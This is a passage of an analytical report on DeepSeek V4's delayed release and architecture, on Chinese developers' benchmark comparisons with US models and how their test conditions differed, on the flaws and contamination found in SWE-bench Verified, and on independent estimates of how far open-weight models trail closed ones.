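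A social media account affiliated with China Central Television gave a more flattering explanation for the delay shortly after the April preview. It claimed that DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software to run well on Ascend, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026). The account has an obvious interest in presenting a delay as progress towards self-reliance, but DeepSeek did do some of this work. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a program that lets chips exchange data while they calculate, which the company tested on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. No source shows that DeepSeek held back a finished model to do this work.

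Fortune (2026) went further, reporting that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train V4. The test in the technical report is much weaker evidence, since the speedups it gives are for running a model and for generating attempts in reinforcement learning. Later reports also make large-scale training on Ascend unlikely:

- In June, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chips were still struggling with training, although they had by then served to refine a DeepSeek model.
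- DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.
- In October, 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 更新强化编程与成本优势，昇腾预训练计划叠加中美政策限制* (2026) described pre-training on Ascend as a plan for the next model, and one that DeepSeek considered its biggest gamble.

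A more ordinary explanation is that V4 was very large and its training did not go smoothly. The technical report describes repeated loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. DeepSeek could go back to an earlier saved version, but the spikes returned. It found that they came with extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse.

DeepSeek found two remedies. It capped the extreme values, and after a spike it temporarily had the router choose experts using slightly older parameters, so that the router and the rest of the model no longer changed in step. The second remedy made training about 20% slower while active. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either works.

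This fits the *South China Morning Post*'s leak about extra training time, so evidence from both before and after the release supports it. But DeepSeek has not said how much time it lost to the spikes or linked them to the delay.

### The preview and the official versions

The April preview consisted of two open-weight models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active (DeepSeek, 2026). The company trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion. Both models can answer directly or reason first, so V4 replaced R1 as well as V3.

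In late June, DeepSeek scheduled the official release for mid-July, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026). It missed that date too. It released V4-Flash on 31 July without V4-Pro, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026). The design was unchanged, but the official Flash beat the much larger Pro preview on the tests listed in Microsoft's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. DeepSeek released the official V4-Pro on 13 August.

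On 10 September, DeepSeek introduced V4.1-Flash, a new design with 552 billion parameters, and said it would phase out V4-Pro. From 14 September, 32 days after V4-Pro's official release, it sent all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready.

In November, users again believed they had found an unannounced model. ifeng reports that a developer ran 50 agent tasks on the service DeepSeek was still calling V4-Pro. The service passed 32, compared with 24 for the August version. The result is better evidence of a new model than a chatbot's description of itself, although it doesn't show that the model was V4.1-Pro.

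### How V4 handles a million tokens

The sparse attention that GLM-5 borrowed from DeepSeek saves computation but not memory. V4 saves both by compressing the earlier tokens first. It alternates between two kinds of layer:

- In compressed sparse attention, the model merges every four tokens into one entry. An indexer then scores the entries and selects the best 1,024 in V4-Pro, or 512 in V4-Flash.
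- In heavily compressed attention, the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry. This leaves so few that it can use all of them without an indexer.

An entry is a weighted average, and the model learns how to set the weights. Suppose four tokens hold the numbers 2, 4, 10 and 0, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The entry is then 0.2 + 0.8 + 6 + 0 = 7. The third token contributes 6 of the 7, and nobody could work out the four original numbers from the total. In the sparse layers, each entry also draws on the previous four tokens, so that information is not cut off at the boundary between groups. Every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most.

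The table shows what V4-Pro stores and uses when it adds a token to a million-token text, excluding those last 128 tokens.

| | Entries stored | Entries used |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, for comparison | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Compressed sparse layer | 250,000 | 1,024 |
| Heavily compressed layer | about 7,800 | about 7,800 |

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs about 2% of the memory that a common attention design would. In a model with V4-Pro's 61 layers, that design would need about 250 gigabytes for a million tokens, so V4-Pro needs about 5. V4-Pro needs 10% of the memory that V3.2 does, and 27% of the computation for each new token. Computation falls less than memory partly because V4-Pro has more active parameters than V3.2, and most of the computation involving those parameters doesn't depend on the text's length.

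DeepSeek also introduced sparse attention much earlier in training than Zhipu did. V4-Flash used full attention for its first trillion tokens and sparse attention for most of the other 31 trillion, so it had far longer than GLM-5 to adapt. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) considers this long-context design more important than the model's benchmark scores, because agents often fail when their record outgrows the available memory.

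One other change appears in the pre-holiday predictions. Each layer of a language model normally adds its result to a running record that passes through the whole network. V4 keeps four such records and mixes them between layers. Unrestricted mixing can make the numbers grow out of control. If they grew 5% per layer, for instance, they would be about 20 times as large after 61 layers. DeepSeek's manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) prevent this by making the weights in each row and column of the mixing matrix add up to 1.

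V4.1-Flash needs even less memory, storing about 890 bytes per token, according to 虎嗅网, or 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens. It uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each one it writes, which suits agents because they read far more than they write.

### How accurate the reports were

| Report before the holiday | Kind of source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Release in mid-February | Leak from two insiders | Wrong. The preview came on 24 April. |
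| Only a minor update first, because the flagship needed more training | Leak from unnamed sources | Right about the flagship. The update may have been the new chatbot version. |
| Better than Claude and GPT at coding | Leak about internal tests | Not borne out by DeepSeek's later tests |
| Handles very long coding prompts | Leak from two insiders | Right. Both models accept a million tokens. |
| Uses mHC and Engram | Analysts' inference from papers | Right about mHC. DeepSeek does not list Engram among the main upgrades. |
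| The February chatbot is V4 | Users' inference | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion active | Rumour | Wrong. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and 49 billion. |

The leak about coding is the hardest to judge, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows which models and tasks the employees compared. In the technical report, DeepSeek says V4-Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its internal agent tests and came close to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was available in January, so three months later V4 was still behind January's best Claude model. The employees may have used a narrower set of tasks.

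The insiders were right about what DeepSeek was building but expected it too early. Employees could describe the long context window months ahead because it was a design decision, but the release date depended on training that had not finished.

### Planning a launch around a rival's rumoured date

Companies that released their models before the holiday did not have to share attention with V4. It is unknown whether any of them hurried because they expected it. In the earlier example with ten units of attention, an early release was better by two units whether or not the rumoured rival appeared.

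If hurrying helps only when the rival actually releases its model, a company needs to judge how likely that is. Suppose hurrying loses the company 2 units of value because its model is less polished, but prevents a loss of 4 if the rival releases in the same week. The company should then hurry only if it thinks the chance of that is above 50%. The Information published its report five weeks ahead and warned that the date could change, so the report was a poor basis for this judgement. Even DeepSeek's own date in July was wrong by about two weeks for V4-Flash and four for V4-Pro.

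The delay did put DeepSeek at some disadvantage. In February, V4 would have competed with Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. By 24 April, Moonshot and Zhipu had released K2.6 and GLM-5.1, and DeepSeek rated V4-Pro only level with them on public agent tests. By August, Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) was describing the official V4-Pro as an attempt to regain ground against Chinese rivals.

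Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu fell by more than 9% when DeepSeek released the V4 preview, according to Fortune, even though both companies had released new models ten weeks earlier.

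## Benchmark scores the developers reported against US models

Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Alibaba each published their new model's test scores beside those of US models. The Chinese models came within five points of the best US score at fixing software bugs and beat most of the US models at searching the web. But each company ran the tests differently, and many of the gaps are so small that chance or a change in test conditions could explain them.

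### The scores

Most of the reports include these five tests:

- SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 software faults, all from Python projects. The model sees a written description of each fault but not the tests that will judge its repair.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, in fields such as system administration and scientific computing.
- BrowseComp measures whether an agent can find obscure facts online.
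- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) asks expert-level questions from many academic subjects. Developers run it with and without tools such as web search.
- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions that experts answer correctly and most other people get wrong.

The table gives scores in percent. Each Chinese model's scores come from its developer. The scores for Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro come from Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5*. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), except its score on HLE without tools, which MiniMax measured.

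| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | BrowseComp | HLE, no tools | HLE, with tools | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 50.8 | 74.9 | 31.5 | 51.8 | 87.6 |
| GLM-5 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 75.9 | 30.5 | 50.4 | 86.0 |
| M2.5 | 80.2 | | 76.3 | 19.4 | | 85.2 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 76.5 | 55.8 | 77.3 | 32.4 | 54.2 | 88.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 76.4 | 52.5 | 78.6 | 28.7 | 48.3 | 88.4 |
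| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 59.3 | 67.8 | 28.4 | 43.4 | 87.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 65.4 | 83.7 | 30.7 | 53.0 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 65.8 | 35.4 | 45.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 54.2 | 59.2 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 91.9 |

The Chinese models did best against the US models on tests that allowed tools. Every Chinese model with a reported score on BrowseComp or HLE with tools beat Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on that test. Without tools, none matched GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro on HLE or GPQA Diamond. M2.5 had the most uneven results, with the highest SWE-bench score of the five but by far the lowest HLE score, below even the 22.2% of its predecessor, M2.1.

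The HLE columns mix two versions of the test. The scores for Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Doubao cover only the questions without images, which seem to be easier. According to the hosting company DeepInfra, which reproduces Moonshot's model card, K2.5 scored 31.5% on the text questions and 21.3% on those with images, or 30.1% overall. For the results with tools, Zhipu compared GLM-5's score on the text questions with US models' scores on the full test. K2.5 with tools scored 1.6 points higher on the text questions than on the full test, so the mismatch explains only part of GLM-5's lead of about five points over GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

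### The US models they chose

All five developers compared their models with Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. ByteDance and MiniMax added Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model. Only MiniMax included Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. Moonshot could not have, because it released K2.5 in January. Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba released their models six to eleven days after Opus 4.6, which left little time to rerun every test, although MiniMax ran some.

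Leaving out Opus 4.6 made little difference on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored almost the same as Opus 4.5. On BrowseComp, however, GLM-5 scored eight points above Opus 4.5 but eight below Opus 4.6. On HLE with tools, it scored seven points above Opus 4.5 but nearly three below Opus 4.6. Zhipu's table therefore made GLM-5 appear to beat the best US models on both tests, when a higher-scoring US model was already on sale.

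Some news coverage made this harder to notice. VentureBeat (2026) wrote that GLM-5's 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified was approaching "Claude Opus 4.6 (80.9)". In Zhipu's table, 80.9% is the score of Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 does not appear. The two Opus models' scores differ by only 0.1 points, but the mistake gives the impression that Zhipu had tested GLM-5 against Anthropic's newest model.

### How MiniMax ran its tests

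MiniMax published unusually detailed notes on its test conditions. For its main SWE-bench score, it used Claude Code as the scaffold, replaced the standard instructions with its own, and averaged four runs. It also ran M2.5 and Opus 4.6 in two other scaffolds, keeping each scaffold's standard instructions.

| Scaffold | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.2 | |
| Droid | 79.7 | 78.9 |
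| OpenCode | 76.1 | 75.9 |

MiniMax used the best of its three results in its headline. M2.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 in both scaffolds where MiniMax gives a score for each model, but Opus 4.6's scores in those scaffolds were two to five points below the 80.8% Anthropic reports. Instructions also affect scores. Anthropic raised its reported score for Opus 4.6 to 81.4% by telling the model to use tools more than 100 times and write its own tests first.

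MiniMax made more changes for Terminal-Bench 2.0. It edited the files that set up the container (the isolated computer environment) for some tasks it considered faulty. It gave every task eight processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory, a set of basic tools and a two-hour limit. It reran any task for which the scaffold returned an empty final answer.

There are reasonable arguments for these changes, since a broken task doesn't measure a model's ability and a short time limit partly tests the speed of the company's servers. But a result from the changed test isn't comparable with one from the original. Anthropic kept the original time limits, so Opus 4.6 had less time on any task whose limit was under two hours.

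The BrowseComp scores of Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax all come from runs in which the scaffold deleted the full history. MiniMax set the threshold for deletion at 30% of the context window, and the other three may have used different ones. According to Alibaba Cloud, this method raised Qwen 3.5's score to 78.6%, from 69.0% when the scaffold removed only older tool results.

Clearing the history made an even bigger difference for Opus 4.5. Zhipu lists it at 37.0% without clearing and 67.8% with it, while Moonshot lists 57.8% with it. M2.5's lead over Opus 4.5 is therefore 39, 18 or 8 points, depending on the figure used. In DeepInfra's copy of Moonshot's table, a missing cell has shifted that row, so the 57.8% appears under GPT-5.2.

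MiniMax also reported results on several of its own tests, including VIBE-Pro for building applications, RISE for professional research, and GDPval-MM for office work. On GDPval-MM, M2.5 won an average of 59.0% of comparisons with other leading models, with a language model as the judge. The answers to private tests are less likely to be in anyone's training data, but outsiders can't check the tasks or the judging. MiniMax also brought in finance and law professionals to define its standards for office work and to help build the training data, so M2.5 may have been trained on the kind of work that scores well on these tests.

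### One test, five sets of conditions

The other developers changed Terminal-Bench 2.0 as well:

- Moonshot switched off K2.5's reasoning mode, because its way of managing the history in that mode did not work with the test's standard scaffold, Terminus-2.
- Zhipu allowed two hours per task in Terminus-2, and removed the time limit altogether when it ran the test in Claude Code.
- ByteDance Seed left out three tasks for reasons of network access and security, and adapted the rest to its own system.

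Doubao's 55.8% corresponds to 48 of the 86 tasks that remained after three were left out. With those three included, its score would have been between 53.9%, if it had failed them all, and 57.3%, if it had solved them all.

Correcting the tasks can matter more. GLM-5's score in Terminus-2 rose from 56.2% to 60.7% when Zhipu ran it on a version of the test with clearer instructions. That is above the 59.3% Zhipu lists for Opus 4.5, but Zhipu gives no score for Opus 4.5 on the corrected version, so it is unclear which model was better.

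Changing the scaffold can raise one model's score and lower another's. In Zhipu's tests, moving from Terminus-2 to Claude Code raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 39.3% to 46.4% but lowered GLM-4.7 from 41.0% to 32.8%. GLM-4.7 went from 1.7 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 to 13.6 points behind it.

The US scores vary just as much. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.2 has 54.0% in the tables from Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, and 62.4% in ByteDance's. Anthropic's table gives 64.7%, but that score is for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version for programming, running in OpenAI's own scaffold. Anthropic measured 57.5% for the same model in Terminus-2. GLM-5 would beat GPT-5.2 by two points using the 54.0% figure but lose by six using the 62.4% figure.

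ByteDance listed a BrowseComp score of 77.9% for GPT-5.2, just above Doubao's 77.3%. The GPT-5.2 figure is high partly because ByteDance favoured its rivals on agent tests, giving each the higher of its official score and the one ByteDance measured. When ByteDance aligned the test settings, GPT-5.2 scored only 65.3%.

The HLE results show why comparing scores from different developers is risky. ByteDance measured no-tools scores of 23.7% for Opus 4.5, 29.9% for GPT-5.2 and 33.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, each four to six points below Zhipu's figure for the same model. Something in ByteDance's procedure probably made the test harder, which would have affected Doubao too. Doubao's 32.4% may therefore be a better result than it appears beside GLM-5's 30.5%.

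Small choices in how a test is run can change a score by several points. *τ²-Bench* tests agents in simulated customer service, and its official program deletes the model's earlier reasoning as a conversation continues. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports that this lowers scores by 3 to 5 points compared with keeping the reasoning since the user's last message.

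### How much a gap of one point means

Suppose two companies could agree on every test condition. Their scores would still depend partly on which problems happened to be in the test. The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if someone replaced the problems with others of the same kind. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* problems, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

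A score of 80% on 500 problems has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the true score is therefore about 76.5% to 83.5%. All nine models' SWE-bench scores in the main table are within or very close to this range.

When two scores come from separate sets of problems and each has a standard error of 1.8 points, the standard error of their difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. In Droid, M2.5 scored 79.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 78.9%. The 0.8-point gap is less than a third of that standard error, so it provides almost no evidence that M2.5 is better.

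However, MiniMax tested both models on the same problems, which allows a more precise comparison. Only the problems that one model solves and the other fails affect the difference between their scores. If each model solves about half of these, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the number of such problems, divided by 500.

A gap of 0.8 points is four problems. The table shows four ways in which it could arise.

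| Problems on which they disagree | Solved only by M2.5 | Solved only by Opus 4.6 | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 82 | 78 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 52 | 48 | 2.0 points |
| 40 | 22 | 18 | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 points |

The top row applies if the two models' successes are independent, so the error is the same as with separate sets of problems. In practice, the same problems tend to be hard for different models, which makes disagreements rarer and the comparison more precise.

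But a four-problem gap in a single run can't show which model is better, even in the bottom row, where their results match most closely. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all four would favor the same model one time in eight. MiniMax's post gives only total scores, so readers can't tell which row is closest to the actual results.

Testing both models on the same problems helps more when the gap is larger. GLM-5 scored 3.1 points below Opus 4.5, which could easily be chance with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the two models got different results on only 60 problems, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the gap would just reach the usual threshold of two standard errors. But this comparison requires running both models under the same conditions, and Zhipu probably copied its Opus 4.5 figure from Anthropic, since the two figures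 are identical.

MiniMax averaged four runs for its main score, and Anthropic averaged 25. Averaging reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it does not make the test's 500 problems more representative of programming in general.

Scores on the smaller tests are less precise. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so a score of 55% has a standard error of 5.3 points. On GPQA Diamond, a score of 88% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The five Chinese models scored between 85.2% and 88.9% on that test, which is too close to rank them reliably.

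### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February, a week after Alibaba released Qwen 3.5, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from an earlier version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision: many of the remaining problems are faulty, and models have seen some of the answers.

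OpenAI noticed that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, it examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly of two kinds:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. In one case, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail.
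- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for work that the description did not request. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics program, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three.

The 59.4% is a share of only the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score about 84%, only three points above Opus 4.5.

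Models may have seen the problems and their solutions in training, because both come from public software projects that AI developers use as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini reproduced a problem's description and the exact fix when given only the problem's identification number.

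These two faults make each other worse. A model that has memorized the official solution can supply the function name a narrow test requires, while a better programmer who has never seen the solution would have to guess it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled an option, mentioned in the project's release notes, that the tests required but the problem description did not clearly ask for.

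The highest and lowest SWE-bench scores in the main table differ by only 4.7 points, or about 24 problems, which is fewer than the 31 that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved. The ranking of Chinese and US models could therefore depend more on what each model had seen in training than on how well it can program.

OpenAI had an interest in dropping a test on which Anthropic was slightly ahead, but it also published evidence against its own model. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the independent research group Epoch AI, also labels the benchmark flawed. OpenAI did not test any Chinese models, so its study can't show whether they had an advantage or a disadvantage. Zhipu and MiniMax both trained on large numbers of public software fixes, so their training data probably included some of the test problems unless they filtered them out.

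OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers there, and no model could reproduce a complete solution. GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on this test, compared with 50.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 46.9% for Doubao 2.0 Pro. Its leads of 4.9 and 8.7 points were larger than its leads of 3.2 and 3.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. Familiar problems may have hidden part of the gap on SWE-bench Verified, but SWE-bench Pro is also harder, and harder problems can separate models that do equally well on easy ones.

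The newer tests have needed corrections too. *Veritas* (2026) cites a second version of SWE-bench Pro from September 2026. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks from version 3.0 and fixed 19 others.

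## Independent tests and the size of the gap with US models

Having one organisation test every model under the same conditions avoids most of the problems with the developers' tables. Outside testers confirmed that GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 were among the best open-weight models so far, but in several tests the two trailed the US models by more than their developers had reported. Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from about two months to ten, depending on the test, the date, and the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

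### How the February models scored

The Intelligence Index, compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, combines ten tests in areas such as office work, programming, long documents and science. Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5*, states that GLM-5 scored 50, up from 42 for GLM-4.7. No open-weight model had reached 50 before. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released eight days after GLM-5, had a score of 57 in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

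One of the ten tests, AA-Omniscience, penalises a model for inventing facts. GLM-5 improved on it by 35 points, which Hugging Face's *GLM-5* attributes to the model being better at declining questions it can't answer. Developers also report results on two of the other tests, HLE and GPQA Diamond, and even an outside tester can't rule out that a developer trained its model on similar questions.

GLM-5 scored 1452 points in LMArena's blind votes on text answers. It was the highest-ranked open model, as Zhipu says, but only 11th overall. Zhipu's claim that it is "on par" with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro fits less well with that ranking, although the leading models can be only a few points apart.

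Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. It uses a statistical model to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. The table lists scores from Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, in order of model release.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 144.2–154.3 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
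| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.9 | 147.3–157.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | 150.9–161.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | 152.4–163.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 153.1–164.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 146.6 | 143.9–153.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 16 February 2026 | 146.1 | 143.0–153.0 |

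K2.5 scored higher on the ECI than GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which supports Moonshot's claim that it was the strongest open-weight model. Zhipu's claims were less well supported. Zhipu reported that across eight benchmarks GLM-5 was comparable to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and better than Gemini 3 Pro. On the ECI, GLM-5 was 3.3 points below Opus 4.5, which is within the margin of error, but about seven points below both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen 3.5 Plus, the hosted version of Alibaba's model, scored almost the same as GLM-5.

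The two indexes also rank different Chinese models first. GLM-5 led the open models on the Artificial Analysis index, but K2.5 scored 1.6 points higher than GLM-5 on the ECI. The margins of error are too wide for either ranking to be certain.

K2.5 did worse on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which a model has to work out a rule from a few examples. The organisers keep some puzzles private so developers can't easily train on them. K2.5 scored below xAI's Grok 4, which is more than six months older.

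The research organisation METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It measured K2.5's predecessor, Kimi K2 Thinking, at just under an hour, about the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months before K2 Thinking.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* applies the same kind of measure to hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts a little over three hours. GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. The length of tasks that models could complete half the time had doubled every 5.7 months among those released since 2024, so GLM-5 could presumably match that success rate on tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

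This result depends heavily on how many tokens a model may use. When the testers reran GPT-5.3-Codex's failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, its task length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the usual rate of progress, that increase would take about ten months. A lag of 5.7 months is therefore informative only if both models had similar budgets.

### Calculating a lag in months

A gap of seven points means little to most readers, so analysts often convert it into time. They find the first US model to reach the Chinese model's score and count the days between the two releases.

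K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had come close in 2025, with 147.3 and 147.4. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored higher, with 150.0. K2.5 was released on 27 January 2026, so it was 173 days, or 5.7 months, behind.

GLM-5's score of 146.6 is only 1.6 points lower, but o3 passed that level on 16 April 2025, so the same calculation puts GLM-5 301 days behind, or almost ten months. The extra four months come mostly from the slow progress of US models between April and August 2025, when the best ECI score rose by less than three points.

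To allow for this uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times, each time on a different random sample of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with a US model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. By this rule, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. If the open model's score has to be higher outright, as in the calculations above, the average is six months.

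The four-month figure therefore favors the open models. It measures the time since they were last not clearly worse, when they may still have been somewhat worse.

The gap also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. On 19 April, the best open model was GLM-5.1, whose score of 149.9 was just short of GPT-5's, and the gap had grown to 255 days. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level 153 days earlier, so the gap shrank by more than three months. An estimate made just after a major Chinese release will look much better for China than one made just before it.

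### Unreleased models and prices

These calculations use release dates, but companies often finish models before they release them. Suppose a US company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, while a Chinese company releases its model as soon as it is ready. The gap between the release dates would then be three months smaller than the gap between the dates the models were ready. If both companies wait equally long, the two gaps are the same. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so its estimate may be too low.

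The public figure is still the right one for a customer, who can't buy an unreleased model. It is less useful to a government that wants to know which country's laboratories are ahead.

At launch, GLM-5 cost $3.20 per million output tokens and Opus 4.6 cost $25, so seven attempts with GLM-5 cost less than one with Opus if all the attempts are the same length. If Opus solves 70% of a company's tasks and GLM-5 solves 50%, two attempts with GLM-5 would solve 75% for about a quarter of the price of one with Opus, provided the attempts are independent and the company can check the results automatically. In practice, a model often fails the same task repeatedly, so the second attempt would add less than this.

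On a fixed budget, the cheaper model may produce better results even though it is months behind on a benchmark. This doesn't help customers whose tasks are too hard for the cheaper model or who can't tell a good result from a bad one.

### From February to December

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months on average, using data going back to January 2023. Its estimate for early 2026 was four months, so the Chinese releases before the Lunar New Year did not close the gap. They mainly kept pace with US companies, which released Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same month.

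Government testers examined some of the later models. In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

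The newsletter Interconnects estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, had narrowed the gap further, to three to five months from a disputed six to nine. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete and estimated a gap of 4.4 months, which means that closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could.

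Mozilla also found that the task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That is a long extrapolation from few releases, and a few strong US models would be enough to invalidate it.

In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated the lag with another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparing models over long periods. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The best US model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

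By the same method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it alarmed investors in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Among models that anyone can download, Chinese ones were therefore about three months ahead of American ones.

### Why the estimate for cybersecurity is twice as large

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, estimated a gap about twice as large as Raschka's, using a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160 points, which falls between the scores that *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists for GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). OpenAI had released those models about seven and six months before the estimate. The best US models had since reached 171.

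Part of the difference from Raschka's figure comes from timing. Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in August, so about two of the six or seven months came after its release. Raschka's figure includes only 29 days of waiting. At release, GLM-5.3 was roughly four months behind in cybersecurity, and K3.1 Pro was two months behind in general ability.

The two estimates also concern different models, since Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, after Epoch AI made its estimate.

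The remaining difference may reflect a real weakness in cybersecurity, where an agent has to work through a long series of steps. But there is little evidence for the exact size of the gap. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests. AISI used its own tests and older Chinese models, and its estimate of four to seven months overlaps with Epoch AI's.

Other specialised tests show larger gaps than the general indexes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, which test visual and spatial reasoning.

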